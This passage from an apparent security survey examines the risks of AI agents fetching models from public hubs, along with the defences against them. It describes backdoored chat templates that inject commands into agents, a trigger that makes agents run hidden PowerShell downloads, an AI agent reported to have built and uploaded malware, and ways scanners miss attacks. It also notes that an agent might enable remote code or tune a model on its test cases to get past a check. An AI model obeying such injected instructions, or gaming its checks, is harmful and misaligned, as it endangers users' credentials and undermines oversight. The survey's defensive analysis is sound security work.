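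The evidence is better on what can happen when an agent holds credentials. Fogel and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent a language model with an altered chat template and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials that reached the payment page, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. They also ran three models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. The agents carried out the attacker's task in 61%, 69% and 19% of cases when the trigger was present, and in at most 0.8% when it was absent. A defence that marks outside text as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the harmful instructions came from the template.

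In these trials, and in those of Zhan and colleagues, the compromised model was the one controlling the agent. A fetching agent usually keeps its own language model and uses the downloaded one as a tool. A backdoored water model can only return a wrong map, because it has no way to send an email or read a password. A pickle file or remote code is more dangerous because it can use whatever the agent's account can reach. Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, lists cloud credentials, login keys and access tokens among what the Transformers flaw could expose. Nobody seems to have measured how often fetching agents have such credentials within reach when they load a model.

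## Scans of public hubs and reports of real attacks

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many models on public hubs would harm a user who loaded them. Three large-scale studies looked for security problems, and their counts range from five to well over a hundred thousand. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) covers models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a search of the same hub for malicious model files, carried out for a security project called Malspark. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examines apps that run models on Hugging Face and two other platforms.

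| Study | What the scan covered | What it looked for | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, using Protect AI's scans | 1.4 million repositories by April 2025 | Unsafe or harmful content in many file formats | 16,977 models by January 2026 |
| Düzgün | 3,273,389 repositories on 26 November 2026 | Harmful chat templates, and programs hidden at the end of GGUF files | 5 models |
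| Gu and colleagues | 972,546 apps, September 2024 to December 2025 | Outdated components with known flaws | 139,475 apps |
| Gu and colleagues | The same apps | Planted malicious code | 27 apps |

### Vulnerable, flagged and malicious

These counts measure different things, so they don't conflict. A malicious model contains something that a person put there to do harm. A vulnerable model has a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. A flag means only that a file matched one of a scanner's rules, so a flagged model may be malicious, vulnerable or a false alarm. Gu and colleagues counted both kinds of problem in the same apps and found more than 5,000 apps with known flaws for each one with planted code.

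Some of the 16,977 flagged models are probably harmless in practice, though Nguyen and colleagues call them all vulnerable. The flagged model that appears most often in public code is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. Another is the developer's own release of YOLO11, a popular image model. The flags came from automatic scans, so any errors in the scans also affect the study's results.

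Düzgün's count is low partly because the scan looked in few places. It would presumably have missed a harmful pickle file. It also covered a single day, so it left out anything Hugging Face had already removed, including two malicious models from a campaign two days earlier. Most repositories contain no GGUF files. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, puts the number that do at 226,310, so the five malicious models are one in 45,000 of those, compared with one in 655,000 of all repositories.

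The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on whether we count flagged models or malicious ones. If Protect AI's database still covered 1.4 million repositories in January 2026, about 1.2% of them were flagged; if the database had grown, the share was lower. A share of 1.2% is nearly 8,000 times the share that Düzgün found to be malicious. Over 1,000 independent random fetches, an agent would almost certainly fetch a flagged model at the 1.2% rate, but would have only a 0.15% chance of fetching a malicious one at Düzgün's rate.

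### Flagged models in public code

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether anybody uses the flagged models. They searched public code on GitHub for each model's exact name and found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories. Some of these repositories may never load the model they name, and the search missed programs that assemble the name from parts.

Apart from test models, the most widely used one classifies the sentiment of a text and has had more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI flagged it because of its pickle file. Nguyen and colleagues describe how an attack through this model might work but don't report an actual attack. The weakness can also spread through fine-tuning. Only four of the 24 other models made from this one have switched to the safer Safetensors format.

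The researchers studied how programs load flagged models, using 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories and excluding test files. They turned each file into a graph showing how the model's name passes between steps of the program, then used software to find recurring patterns in the graphs. Developers typically passed the name straight to a loading function, stored it in a variable first, or passed it through a function of their own. Some programs loaded the model only under a condition, such as when no copy was on the disk yet. None of the 195 patterns included a check of the file's hash or publisher.

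This method finds habits, so it could have missed a few careful developers. It also can't detect a check somebody made by hand before writing the code. The evidence on settings is more direct. Nguyen and colleagues found 533 places where a program had no protection when it loaded a model flagged for unsafe loading. In 272 of them, the program used a loading function that the researchers classed as having no safeguard. In the other 261, a safeguard existed, but the developer had left it out or turned it off. Separately, 48 places allowed remote code.

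A developer who writes a model's name into a program has in effect made a fixed catalogue with one entry. These results are a reason not to assume that someone who chose a model in advance also checked it. Language models learn to program partly from public code, so agents that fetch models may have picked up the same habits.

A clean model file doesn't protect against a compromised loader. Nguyen and colleagues mention an attack that altered the software for running YOLO models so that it ran cryptocurrency-mining malware before loading any model. Anyone who installed that version to build a fixed catalogue would have been affected too.

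### Agents do not pick models at random

An agent's risk per fetch depends on what it searches for and how it ranks the results, so the share of bad models on a hub does not measure that risk.

All five models Düzgün found were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated" (without refusals). *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the hub had more than 6,500 models with such tags in July 2026. An agent that picked one of 6,500 at random would get a malicious one about once in 1,300 tries, some 500 times the rate for the whole hub. This is a rough estimate because the two counts are four months apart. An agent looking for a water model would never have considered any of the five.

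Attackers can also upload malicious models of a kind that many users want. One malicious water model at the top of the search results would barely change the share of malicious models on the hub, but every agent that took the first result would fetch it.

### A fake OpenAI repository

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter in May 2026. The attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to the genuine documentation. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

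The security company HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two formats: a first name, a last name and three digits (504 accounts), or an adjective, a noun and four digits (153 accounts). HuggingGPT shortlists models by downloads, so it would have favoured this repository if the repository had the right task tag. Checking the account name would have exposed the fake, but comparing the model card with OpenAI's would have helped little.

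Unlike the original, the copied card told users to download the repository and run one of two files. The program printed fake training output, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. On Windows, this installed malware that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without a message, so an agent on a typical Linux server would not have been infected. The attacker could replace the command at any time without changing the repository, so pinning the repository would not have prevented changes in what the program did.

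Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories containing a nearly identical program, all uploaded under another account on 24 April. Most had names that referred to well-known models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### A campaign run by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog reported malicious models that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the report. That day, a new account had published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, a repository that looked like a fine-tuned version of a small Llama model. It contained code that stole passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded it, and no real weights. The code ran if the user allowed remote code, and two pickle files in the repository also contained copies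 of it.

The code ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after the upload and sent stolen data to a Hugging Face repository. The data included the agent's access key for its language model, a database password and a list of the agent's tasks. From this data, JFrog identified the agent as ARTEX, a program for attacking computer systems, running on GPT-5.4, but did not identify the person directing it.

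Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published a second model, mistral-7b-utterance. It lacked even a fake weights file, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. A fetching agent that allowed remote code and tried to load the model would have received an error only after the harmful code had run, so an execution check would have rejected the model too late.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories on the same day. Nine of them only tested how a loader handles malformed files. The only stolen data JFrog found came from the attacker, so there is no known victim.

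ThreatRoundup notes that PyTorch, the library that usually opens such pickle files, has blocked this kind of attack by default since version 2.6. Some of the 261 loading calls that Nguyen and colleagues counted as unprotected may therefore be safer than they look if the developers use that version or a later one.

### Two campaigns in GGUF files

The five models that Düzgün found came from two accounts. One of them, Mir2k, uploaded two language models on 22 and 24 November 2026, each with a Windows program hidden after the end of the weights, where loaders never read. The models worked normally, and antivirus software did not flag them. On 26 November, the account changed the chat templates so that the models began every answer with a command. Running that command extracted and started the hidden program, which stole browser passwords, recorded keystrokes and mined cryptocurrency.

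Because of the delay, someone building a catalogue who tested the models' behaviour on 25 November would have seen nothing wrong. Pinning that version would have kept out the later command, but the hidden program would still have been in the file.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that one of these models had 1,488 downloads and the other 458 by 27 November. The account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models expected soon. Cornelißen's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) gives Qwen4-27B as an example. An attacker could upload a malicious model to such a repository on the day of the real release, when many users and agents search for the name and few genuine copies exist.

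The other account, timdedid, targeted coding agents. On 21 and 22 November, it published three identical copies of a small Qwen model under different names that advertised it for cybersecurity work. The copies had 482 downloads in total. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the chat template added a false system instruction for any agent with access to PowerShell, the Windows command tool, to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

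This attack works mainly when the downloaded model controls an agent that is allowed to run commands. The Mir2k models could be more dangerous to an agent that uses the downloaded model only as a tool, because their command appears in the answer the agent reads. None of the reports includes a test of whether an agent would run the command.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November. A day later, Cornelißen found one of the timdedid files still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where it had 173 downloads. Its hash matched that of the malicious file. An agent that searches several hubs could therefore still have fetched a model that Hugging Face had blocked.

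### How long the bad models lasted

Where the upload date is known, the malicious repositories in these reports were online for about two weeks at most before someone exposed them. An operator could have avoided all of these by accepting only models that had been public and unchanged for a month. People who build a catalogue may do this without trying, because they rarely update it. An agent that fetches models at run time would need an explicit rule, and could not then use the newest models.

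Such a rule would work less well than this record suggests, because researchers are more likely to find attacks that are crude or noisy. Gu and colleagues found planted code in apps that had been online for over a year, and it had spread as users duplicated the apps. An attacker who knew about the rule could also upload a harmful model and wait until it passed.

### Downloads, victims and agents

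Düzgün explains that the more than 2,400 victims in the article's title are actually 2,428 downloads. One person may download a file several times, and security scanners may add to the count. About 80% of the downloads were of the Mir2k models, and users who downloaded those before 26 November got the hidden program without the command that starts it. Later users got the command but had to run it themselves. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be very small.

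The count could also understate the repositories' reach. Downloads rose to 2,807 before Hugging Face disabled the repositories, according to Faisal, and the figure doesn't include Ollama. Disabling a repository doesn't delete existing copies, some of which may be in private catalogues.

None of these incidents involved weights with a backdoor that produces wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues closely examined how code used 289 models, and Protect AI had flagged none of those models for a backdoor. This is weak evidence that such backdoors are rare, because detectors for backdoored weights are unreliable, whereas stolen passwords and hidden programs leave traces that a scanner can recognise. A user who received a wrong map of a lake might also blame the model's quality rather than suspect a backdoor.

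The reports don't include how many of the downloads came from agents. Even for the campaign aimed at coding agents, we know only the total of 482 downloads. Hugging Face already recognises many agents when they use its Python library, so it could publish the share of requests that came from agents for each malicious repository it removes. That would be the most direct evidence yet of whether agents that fetch models encounter harmful ones more often than people do.

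### Catalogues that store only a name

A catalogue that stores only a model's name and downloads the files later is not really fixed, because a stranger may have taken over the name of a deleted account in the meantime. Saraf and Balassiano of Palo Alto Networks demonstrated this problem on two large commercial catalogues in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025).

Google's Vertex AI, a service for running models, listed Hugging Face models that Google had verified would work there. Saraf and Balassiano found several whose publishers had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access. When they deployed the listed model, Vertex AI ran their version, which gave them access to the isolated environment it ran in. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They removed the harmful code from the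 Google example after the demonstration. They had reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment.

Users may get no warning of such a change. If a publisher deletes its account, requests for the model fail until somebody else takes the name, so an attentive operator can notice. But if the publisher first transfers the model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old address to the new one, and they keep working. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same requests return the stranger's model. Saraf and Balassiano report that thousands of open-source projects contain names that somebody could take over in one of these ways.

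A fetching agent that remembers an old address has the same problem, unless it has also stored the hash of the original version.

Anyone who downloads from a hub also depends on the hub's security. AI agents broke into some of Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026, but the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

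## Tests of the available protections

An operator can protect an agent at every step between choosing a model and using its answers. Some protections control where the model files come from, some look for harmful code or limit what it can do, and an acceptance test measures whether the model is accurate enough. Researchers have tested several of these protections, but mostly one at a time and on different sets of models.

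### Catalogues and pinned versions

The strictest protection is to let the agent use only models that have already been approved. The agent's instructions alone won't enforce this, because a coding agent can still write code that downloads models from a public hub. The operator has to block the hub on the network and allow access only to the catalogue or private mirror.

The protection a fixed catalogue offers depends on its rules for admitting models. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) describes the rules for importing Hugging Face models into Microsoft's Azure cloud, which include mandatory security scans, restrictions on remote code, and a requirement to use the Safetensors format. These three requirements don't test whether a model suits its task, so a water model could meet them all and still be useless on a desert lake.

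Pinning reliably reveals later changes to a file, but somebody must first have a good version to pin. An agent fetching a model for the first time has no earlier version to compare it with, so pinning protects only later uses.

Attackers can also alter a mirror or a locally cached copy while the original repository stays clean, as Siddiq and colleagues describe. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends checking the files right after download and ideally again just before loading.

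### Signatures and provenance records

To create a digital signature, the publisher computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The user recomputes the hashes and checks the signature to confirm that the files match what the publisher signed. OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source security, has a standard format for this that keeps the signature in a separate file, so the model doesn't have to change.

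Meiklejohn and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, built a version of model signing that doesn't require publishers to guard a long-lived key. The publisher logs in through an existing account, gets a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, signs the model and records the signature in a public log. Publishers can watch the log for signatures they didn't make. On a server with 128 virtual processors, hashing and signing took 1.4 seconds for a 14-gigabyte model and 32 minutes for a 2.3-terabyte one, with hashing taking up nearly all of the 32 minutes. The time required is therefore a poor reason not to sign a typical specialist model.

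A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but attackers can sign files too. If a stranger registers the invented name northlakes-lab and signs a harmful model under it, the signature will be valid, and the agent is protected only if it knows the signature should come from t-okonjo. Publishers can also sign claims, such as test scores. A signature doesn't make a score accurate, but a user can stop trusting a publisher who signs false claims.

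The signature also has to cover every file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers often sign only the weights or packaged programs, which leaves templates and wrapper code open to changes. Signing the whole release and checking all of it before use prevents the attack the paper examines.

Compressed models are a harder case, because the person who compresses a model is usually not its original publisher. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild the compressed file exactly and confirm that it came from the original weights. For four repositories that disclosed more than most, they worked out two missing details and reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Outsiders could therefore check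 many compressed models if publishers recorded a little more.

Few models on Hugging Face appear to be signed. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% used the hub's own signing feature, though the share may have risen since. NVIDIA now signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF describes a prototype on Google's hub, Kaggle, that signs models automatically during upload. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that users still have to check signatures manually at download, but it also mentions an existing tool for server clusters that checks a model's signature before the program using it can start.

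Records of how models were made are also sparse. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a base model listed for 29.6% of 1.92 million Hugging Face models, and training datasets listed for 7.1%. An agent that required signatures and full records would have to reject most models on the hub.

### Number-only formats and restricted loaders

Refusing pickle files rules out pickle attacks but also excludes some useful models. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle file, and more than a fifth of all such repositories offered no other format. The share of models excluded is probably falling. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in only 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

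A restricted loader is a compromise that opens pickle files but carries out only the operations on an approved list. PyTorch has a single default list for all models. PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list for each model library by analysing which functions the library needs to rebuild its own models. If a file refers to anything not on the list, PickleBall inserts a placeholder that raises an error when the program tries to use it.

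Kellas and colleagues tested PyTorch's default loader and PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries. Both loaders blocked every malicious model. The default loader also blocked 95 harmless models (37.7%), and PickleBall blocked 51 (20.2%).

The results behind these averages differed greatly between libraries. PyTorch's loader accepted every harmless model from twelve libraries and none from the other four. PickleBall accepted most of the models from two of those four, but it still blocked 44 of 63 YOLO models, which recognise objects in images. An agent that mostly needs image models could therefore lose far more than a fifth of its candidates.

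PickleBall added only about 2% to loading time, and making a list took a median of 14 seconds per library. But the researchers had to edit the code of five libraries by hand before the analysis worked, which would be awkward for an agent that has just fetched a model from an unfamiliar library.

### File scanners

A scanner checks a file for signs of harmful code before anyone loads it. Attackers can evade scanners, so a clean result lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

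Most scanners search for the names of risky functions, which causes false alarms because many harmless models use the same functions. DITTO, a scanner by Qin and colleagues, examines how the file uses those functions. It simulates loading without carrying out the risky steps, discards the routine steps, and uses a language model to check whether the rest look like normal loading.

In each of three runs on 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, DITTO flagged every malicious model. It raised an average of seven false alarms per run (0.7% of the harmless models). PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged every malicious model it managed to scan, but also 28.7% of the harmless ones. DITTO took about 4 seconds per model and PickleScan about 0.2.

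If one model in 1,000 is harmful, as in the earlier calculations, DITTO would raise about seven false alarms for each harmful model it found, few enough for an agent to skip every model DITTO flagged. DITTO caught all 92 malicious models in the test, but a scanner that misses 3% of malicious models would still have about a 6% chance of doing the same. The result also depends on which language model DITTO uses. It missed 24 of the 92 with GPT-4.1-nano, all of them demonstrations that did no real damage, and made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

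### Isolation and monitoring at run time

Isolation means running the model where harmful code can reach very little. A model that maps water needs only an image and somewhere to write the map, so an operator can run it without access to the network, passwords or the user's other files. This limits theft and damage but doesn't stop the model from producing a wrong map.

An isolated environment can also be used to observe what a model does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, which loads a model, runs it on made-up input, records its requests to the operating system and compares them with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as reading a password file and then sending data to another computer. Ali and Case measured detection but did not measure how much damage isolation alone would prevent.

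The ModelShield test used the same 336 models as Kellas and colleagues. ModelShield raised no false alarms but caught only 47 of the 84 malicious models. Five of the 37 it missed needed software that wasn't installed, and ModelShield caught them once it was. Four targeted Windows and did nothing on the Linux test machine, and four failed before doing anything. Another 23 ran but did nothing harmful, including 16 that only printed text. The last one was mislabelled and contained no attack.

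ModelShield therefore catches a larger share of working attacks than its overall score of 47 out of 84. The loaders' perfect scores are also less impressive, since many of the files they stopped would have done little harm. However, an attack that waits for a particular input or date could also seem harmless during a test.

| Protection | Malicious models stopped or flagged | Harmless models blocked or flagged |
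|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 of 84 | 95 of 252 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |
| ModelShield | 47 of 84 (52 with missing software installed) | 0 of 252 |
| DITTO | 92 of 92 | 7 of 959 on average (0.7%) |

DITTO's row comes from a different, partly overlapping set of models, and the choice of models matters a great deal. PickleScan flagged 28.7% of harmless models in Qin and colleagues' test but 6.3% in Ali and Case's. An operator should measure false alarms on the kinds of models the agent will try to fetch.

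Ali and Case also ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in the spring of 2026. It found 41 malicious ones, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, and two of these were real malware. One gave the attacker remote control of the user's machine and had 108 downloads in the three days before ModelShield found it.

Ali and Case compared ModelShield with four ordinary scanners on a subset of 10,000 models. The scanners together flagged 565 models, but manual inspection found that only eight of these were malicious. ModelShield caught five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their harmful code ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. Using a scanner alongside ModelShield's monitoring would catch more than either alone, but somebody would have to deal with the scanner's false alarms. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds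 per model. The mean was higher, at 17.8 seconds, because a few models took much longer.

### An acceptance test

A large enough acceptance test shows whether a model is accurate, unlike execution checks, such as SURE-EVAL's four gates, or the protections against harmful code.

Suppose the task requires 80% accuracy, and a candidate gets 85 of 100 held-out cases right. A standard 95% interval for its true accuracy, the Wilson interval, is

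[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed accuracy (0.85), n is the number of cases (100) and z is 1.96. The result is about 77% to 91%. The candidate may well be good enough, but the interval includes values below 80%, so the test hasn't established that it is. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 80% would get at least 85 of 100 right about 13% of the time.

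For the whole interval to be above 80%, the candidate would need 88 correct answers out of 100, or about 250 cases if it kept scoring 85%. The cases also have to be independent. A hundred pixels from one patch of shoreline provide much less evidence than a hundred independent cases, because the model will tend to get them all right or all wrong together.

Testing many candidates on the same cases makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and their errors are independent. Each has about a 13% chance of getting 85 or more of 100 cases right, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.87²⁰, or about 94%. If the agent requires 88, the chance is still about 40%. Real models often fail on the same cases, which lowers these chances but doesn't remove the problem. The agent can use one set of cases to choose a candidate and a fresh set to decide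 whether to accept it, but the user then has to label both sets.

### Failures against protections

The table shows what each protection does about the main failures, assuming that the operator uses it properly.

| Protection | Wrong model chosen | Model set up or used wrongly | Poor model used because none is suitable | Harmful code during loading | Behaviour hidden in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
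| Checked catalogue | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched, and the situation is more common | Reduced | Reduced |
| Pinning | Untouched | Reduced | Untouched | Reduced (later changes only) | Reduced (later changes only) |
| Signature from the expected publisher | Reduced (impostors) | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced | Reduced |
| Number-only files, no remote code | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Stopped, unless the loader has a flaw | Untouched |
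| Pickle scanner | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced | Untouched |
| Isolation | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Reduced (less damage) | Untouched |
| Acceptance test | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched, unless the test includes the trigger |

An operator who worries only about malware could adopt every protection except the catalogue and the acceptance test and still get wrong maps from models that contain no malware. The acceptance test doesn't protect against malware, because the agent has to load the model to run the test. Isolation and the file checks therefore need to come first.

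Backdoored weights are the hardest problem to protect against. The tests of PickleBall, DITTO and ModelShield did not cover behaviour that exists only in the weights, though a catalogue's builder can use the detectors described earlier or choose publishers carefully.

### Costs of closed catalogues and open fetching

The builder of a closed catalogue has to keep retesting models after changes to the loader, removing specialist models that the agent's own language model now outperforms, and adding models for new kinds of work. Agents can't use a new model until somebody adds it to the catalogue. This delay gives others time to discover an attack, but it also delays improvements.

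In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the agent solved far fewer tasks when tools were missing. A builder who knows what work to expect can avoid much of this loss, but a small catalogue is unlikely to be enough for a research group whose questions change every week.

One bad entry in a catalogue can reach every user. As the earlier calculations showed, removing the entry also protects all later tasks, unless users have kept copies.

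Fetching models at run time takes less preparation than using a fixed catalogue, but more checking during the work. Machine time is a small part of the effort. Running both DITTO and ModelShield takes about 22 seconds per model on average, or roughly six hours for 1,000 fetched models and seven minutes for a catalogue of 20. People's time matters more, because they have to investigate alarms and label test cases. A catalogue's test results can be reused if new tasks closely resemble the old ones. If every new task is different, both arrangements need new labelled data.

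A catalogue seems better for repeated work of a known kind, because its builder can justify checking each model carefully when it will be used many times. Fetching becomes more attractive as the work gets more varied, particularly if the operator can isolate each model and has labelled data to test it.

### The agent proposes, a separate check admits

An operator can combine the two arrangements. The agent searches the public hub but can't download anything into its workspace. When it finds a promising model, it submits the repository's address, the exact version and the reason it needs the model. A separate program checks the publisher, rejects pickle files and remote code, scans the files, and loads the model in isolation. If the model also passes an acceptance test, the program adds the pinned version to the catalogue.

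The check has to be outside the agent's control. Otherwise, an agent trying to finish a task might get past an error by allowing remote code to run, or might tune a model on its test cases. Making the test labels inaccessible to the agent prevents such tuning.

The check must also count proposals. If the agent can try again after every rejection, it may eventually get an inadequate model through by luck, just as one of 20 mediocre candidates usually scored 85 in the earlier example. Fresh test cases for each proposal don't solve this, because every attempt is another chance to pass. Limiting the number of attempts, or setting a stricter threshold after each one, would help. An agent that reaches the limit should abstain.

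Parts of this arrangement already exist. CoSAI recommends that organisations check each model's signature and signed claims against a deployment policy, which can also ban pickle files. Azure's import rules do something similar for a commercial catalogue. Neither is evidence of how well an agent would work under such a check.

Xu and colleagues' RemoteEvolver comes closest to a test of the full combination. It used an execution check to decide which fetched tools to add to its collection, but it had no acceptance test and was not tested against planted attacks. The tests of loaders and scanners included malicious files, but no agent choosing models for a task. That combination is therefore a reasonable design built from partly tested components, but its success rate has not been measured.
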